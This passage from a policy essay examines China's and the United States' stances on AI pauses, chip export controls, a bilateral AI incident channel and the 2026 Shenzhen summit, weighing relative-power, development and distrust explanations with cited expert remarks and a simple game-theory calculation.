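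Tong Zhao, a specialist on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, comes closer to the relative-power prediction. He told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. Officials, he said, remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, in which foreign powers forced China to open ports and give up control of its tariffs. He says this memory makes them wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status. Relative power predicts this fear of permanent second place, but a country can also resent an unequal treaty because it is unjust. China signed the 1996 nuclear test ban, which suggests that the wariness has limits.

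In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi next affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The accord applied the same principle to both countries, required no inspections, and did not limit how many chips or warheads either could have. China will evidently accept some AI limits in an agreement with the United States, but this one set no gap between the two countries that China could object to, and it required China to give up very little.

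Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested. So for much of 2025, the reluctance was at least partly American. That changed in October, when Trump saw Xi in the South Korean city of Busan and both promised to cooperate on AI.

### A possible pause

By the spring of 2026 some Chinese experts were discussing limits that went well beyond nuclear weapons. The Economist reports that at an event in the US Capitol in late April, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow its development. It adds that Chinese diplomats had floated the idea of "pausing" AI development, but does not name them or give the terms of the pause.

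A pause would suit a follower that expected to fall further behind, as some of China's leading developers did. At a Beijing conference in January, Justin Lin of Alibaba said there was a less than 20 per cent chance that any Chinese company would overtake companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said that the gap "may actually be widening" (Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*). At the same event, Yao Shunyu of Tencent named chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits, as a main bottleneck, according to ChinaTalk's translated transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

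The idea of a pause therefore gives some support to the relative-power explanation in the case where the leader is pulling away. It also fits a sincere fear of losing control. In June Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance lagged behind (The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). China also appeals to equity when it proposes that Western countries share AI technology with poor ones. Much would depend on the details of the pause. A halt to training that left chip sales free would help China catch up in hardware, while an exemption for poorer countries alone would require some sacrifice from China.

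### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development that would benefit everyone.

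Guo's words about inclusive development echo China's equity texts, and his complaint about confrontation fits a government that suspects its rival's motives. He did not say that AI should advance faster or that no limit would be acceptable.

Commentators in the state press were more direct. Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes three Chinese experts on the American debate. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thinks American companies want others to slow down because Chinese models are catching up, and doubts that any of those companies will slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the warnings an excuse for firms whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, also a trade researcher, blames an American habit of zero-sum thinking. None of the three argues that a slowdown would be unfair to poorer countries.

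Some Chinese commentators see containment in American calls to speed up AI development as well as in calls to slow it down. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI safety as a "hoax", and cites Chinese observers who call the whole debate a "silent AI Cold War" against China. If both positions count as containment, no American statement could count against the theory. The article is still useful evidence that Chinese commentators discuss a limit mostly in terms of who gets ahead.

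The reply does not necessarily contradict the earlier interest in a pause, because Amodei had coupled the slowdown with curbs on chip sales to China. Suppose both countries slowed their model development for a year while the American stock of chips doubled from 14 million to 28 million, and tighter controls allowed China's to grow only from 2 million to 3 million. The American advantage in chips would increase from seven to one to more than nine to one. A government concerned with relative power could therefore reject that package and still accept a freeze on both models and chips. A government concerned mainly with development would also have reason to reject the package.

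### The incident channel and the Shenzhen summit

Later that month Xi and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they did not settle which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on a threshold.

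China could join such a channel under either framing, though reporting an accident might reveal what a company's models can do. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries had both the capability and the responsibility to govern AI well, and should jointly discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards". China usually tells developing countries that the UN should lead on AI. Wang's proposal would instead make China one of two powers that help shape rules for everyone else, with equal standing to the United States rather than the second-tier status that Zhao describes. His proposal is compatible with UN leadership if the UN later adopts the rules, but a government that spoke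 mainly for poorer countries would probably want those countries included from the start.

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not describe any limit on chips or training.

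Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which made it harder for Chinese companies to use hardware abroad that they could not buy at home. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Nevertheless, on 19 November Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

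If The Economist's account of Geneva is right, China's position changed. In 2024 it would not discuss safety until the United States lifted its chip controls, but in 2026 its president raised safety three days after the United States had added another. The events of July and the framework China published in September suggest that concern about losing control had grown. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks Xi also had a more ordinary reason to be agreeable, which was that he needed Trump's goodwill to stop further controls.

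The summit produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It is less clear how far the dialogue has progressed. The governments had scheduled a meeting by November, but the South China Morning Post, cited by The Free Press Journal, reported in December that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

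### Gao Wen and the Hong Kong forum

The clearest Chinese argument against a general slowdown came from Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said at a forum in Hong Kong that opened on 2 December, according to the South China Morning Post. The Free Press Journal and International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) repeat the remark. Xinhua lists the forum's hosts as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore.

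Gao said that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. He was talking about the development of AI itself, not the needs of developing countries. His argument for growth and technical progress would apply equally well in a rich country.

His position was also less absolute than the quotation suggests, since he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. The two men disagree about slowing the whole field, but both would restrict some of the same systems.

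Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, wanted evidence and the market, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. This is a reason to be cautious about Gao's targeted approach, because a regulator can restrict a dangerous system in time only if someone recognises the danger.

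None of these speakers was announcing government policy. Their remarks suggest that Chinese experts would more readily support an emergency channel or a rule against self-modifying systems than a cap on all frontier development.

### Four other explanations

China's interest in economic growth explains much of this record. According to The Economist, Chinese experts tend to see AI as more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says in the Los Angeles Times that China is concentrating on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy. A government with that priority should resist a cap on its total stock of chips more than a cap on the largest training runs. Gao's support for targeted restrictions fits this well. The interest in growth does less to explain why Chinese commentators talk so much about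 American hegemony, though higher growth would also make China more powerful.

China may also doubt that there is a race to AGI worth stopping. Sullivan says Chinese leaders were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI was coming soon and would transform the world, so extreme risks seemed abstract to them. This could explain the Geneva delegates' attitude even if relative power played no part. But a country that did not want AGI would lose little from a cap on the training runs most likely to produce it, so the doubt explains a lack of urgency better than hostility to limits.

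Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks China's lack of interest in AGI is exaggerated. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists watch American work closely, and that Anthropic's Mythos impressed many of them "to the point of despair". Tang Jie told the Beijing conference that Chinese companies should "push AGI further for the world". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment points to the difference in money, saying that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion in May, while leading listed Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. If a shortage of money and chips led China to concentrate on applications, its priorities could change when it had more of both.

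Distrust is harder to separate from relative power, and it could prevent a cap even if both governments would rather pause together than race. In the variant of Gan's game where a secret project has a 35 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 2.45 from breaking out while its rival pauses. If it pauses while its rival cheats, it gets 0.45, compared with 1.0 if both race. Let q be China's estimate of the chance that the United States will comply. Pausing is better for China when 2.5q + 0.45(1 − q) is greater than 2.45q + 1.0(1 − q), which requires q to be above about 92 per cent. On these illustrative figures, China would refuse a cap if it saw even a 10 per cent chance of American cheating.

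Better verification should make China more willing to sign if distrust is its main objection, but China would refuse even a perfectly verified freeze if it is determined not to stay behind the United States. Neither government has allowed the kind of inspection that would show which motive is stronger.

Some Americans suspect instead that China plays down its strength to win better terms in negotiations. The Los Angeles Times describes such a pattern, citing China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations of the Obama years, which Washington came to believe had put American companies at a disadvantage.

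The January conference does not fit that pattern well. Lin and Tang described China's weakness to a mostly Chinese audience in Beijing, and Zhipu had listed its shares that week, which gave its founder good reason to sound confident. Developers who want more chips and public money do, however, have a reason to stress what they lack. By contrast, Qi told foreign readers in a September article that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 per cent. A government trying to win concessions through weakness would hardly want its English-language press to advertise that figure.

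In September 2025, China also said it would no longer seek new developing-country concessions in World Trade Organization negotiations. It could still ask for special treatment in talks on compute, where its disadvantage is large.

### What the complaint about chips can show

Export controls appear throughout the record, from Geneva to the dispute before the Shenzhen summit. China's objection to them fits both framings, because the controls slow both its economy and its armed forces, and a diplomat could use the same words to complain about either.

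After the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible security risks and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. A government that mainly wanted more compute for development would have welcomed the supply. China seems to have cared more about avoiding dependence on an American supplier and keeping a market for its own chipmakers, goals that are closer to security and power than to development. It may also have been holding out for better chips, since the H20 was deliberately weakened.

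The reported demand at Geneva is similarly hard to interpret, because freer chip sales would have given China more compute whether its delegates were motivated by growth or by rivalry. A better test of motive would be an American offer of plentiful chips for civilian use, with monitoring that stopped Chinese developers from combining them for frontier training. China would have reason to accept if it sought growth or developmental equity, and to hold out for unrestricted chips if it was concerned with relative power. However, an objection to foreign monitors could lead it to refuse in either case.

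### American opposition to limits

No American government has made such an offer or proposed a compute cap to China, and the current one opposes general limits. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its technology while it was leading. He put the lead at a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), which is longer than most outside estimates. In Shenzhen he told Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News (2026)).

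Others in Washington have given relative power as the reason. According to Qi's article, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. In June Bessent said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks' office. A month earlier he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

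That last remark is hard to reconcile with Zhao's account of Chinese thinking. The United States is willing to talk because it is ahead, but Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a partner that is ahead of them. If China took the lead, the problem might only reverse, with China more willing to negotiate and the United States less so.

Because the United States opposes strong controls on AI, China can also support them in general terms with little risk, as it did with nuclear disarmament in 1963. If a Chinese diplomat suggests a pause in AI today, Washington is unlikely to agree and ask to inspect China's data centres.
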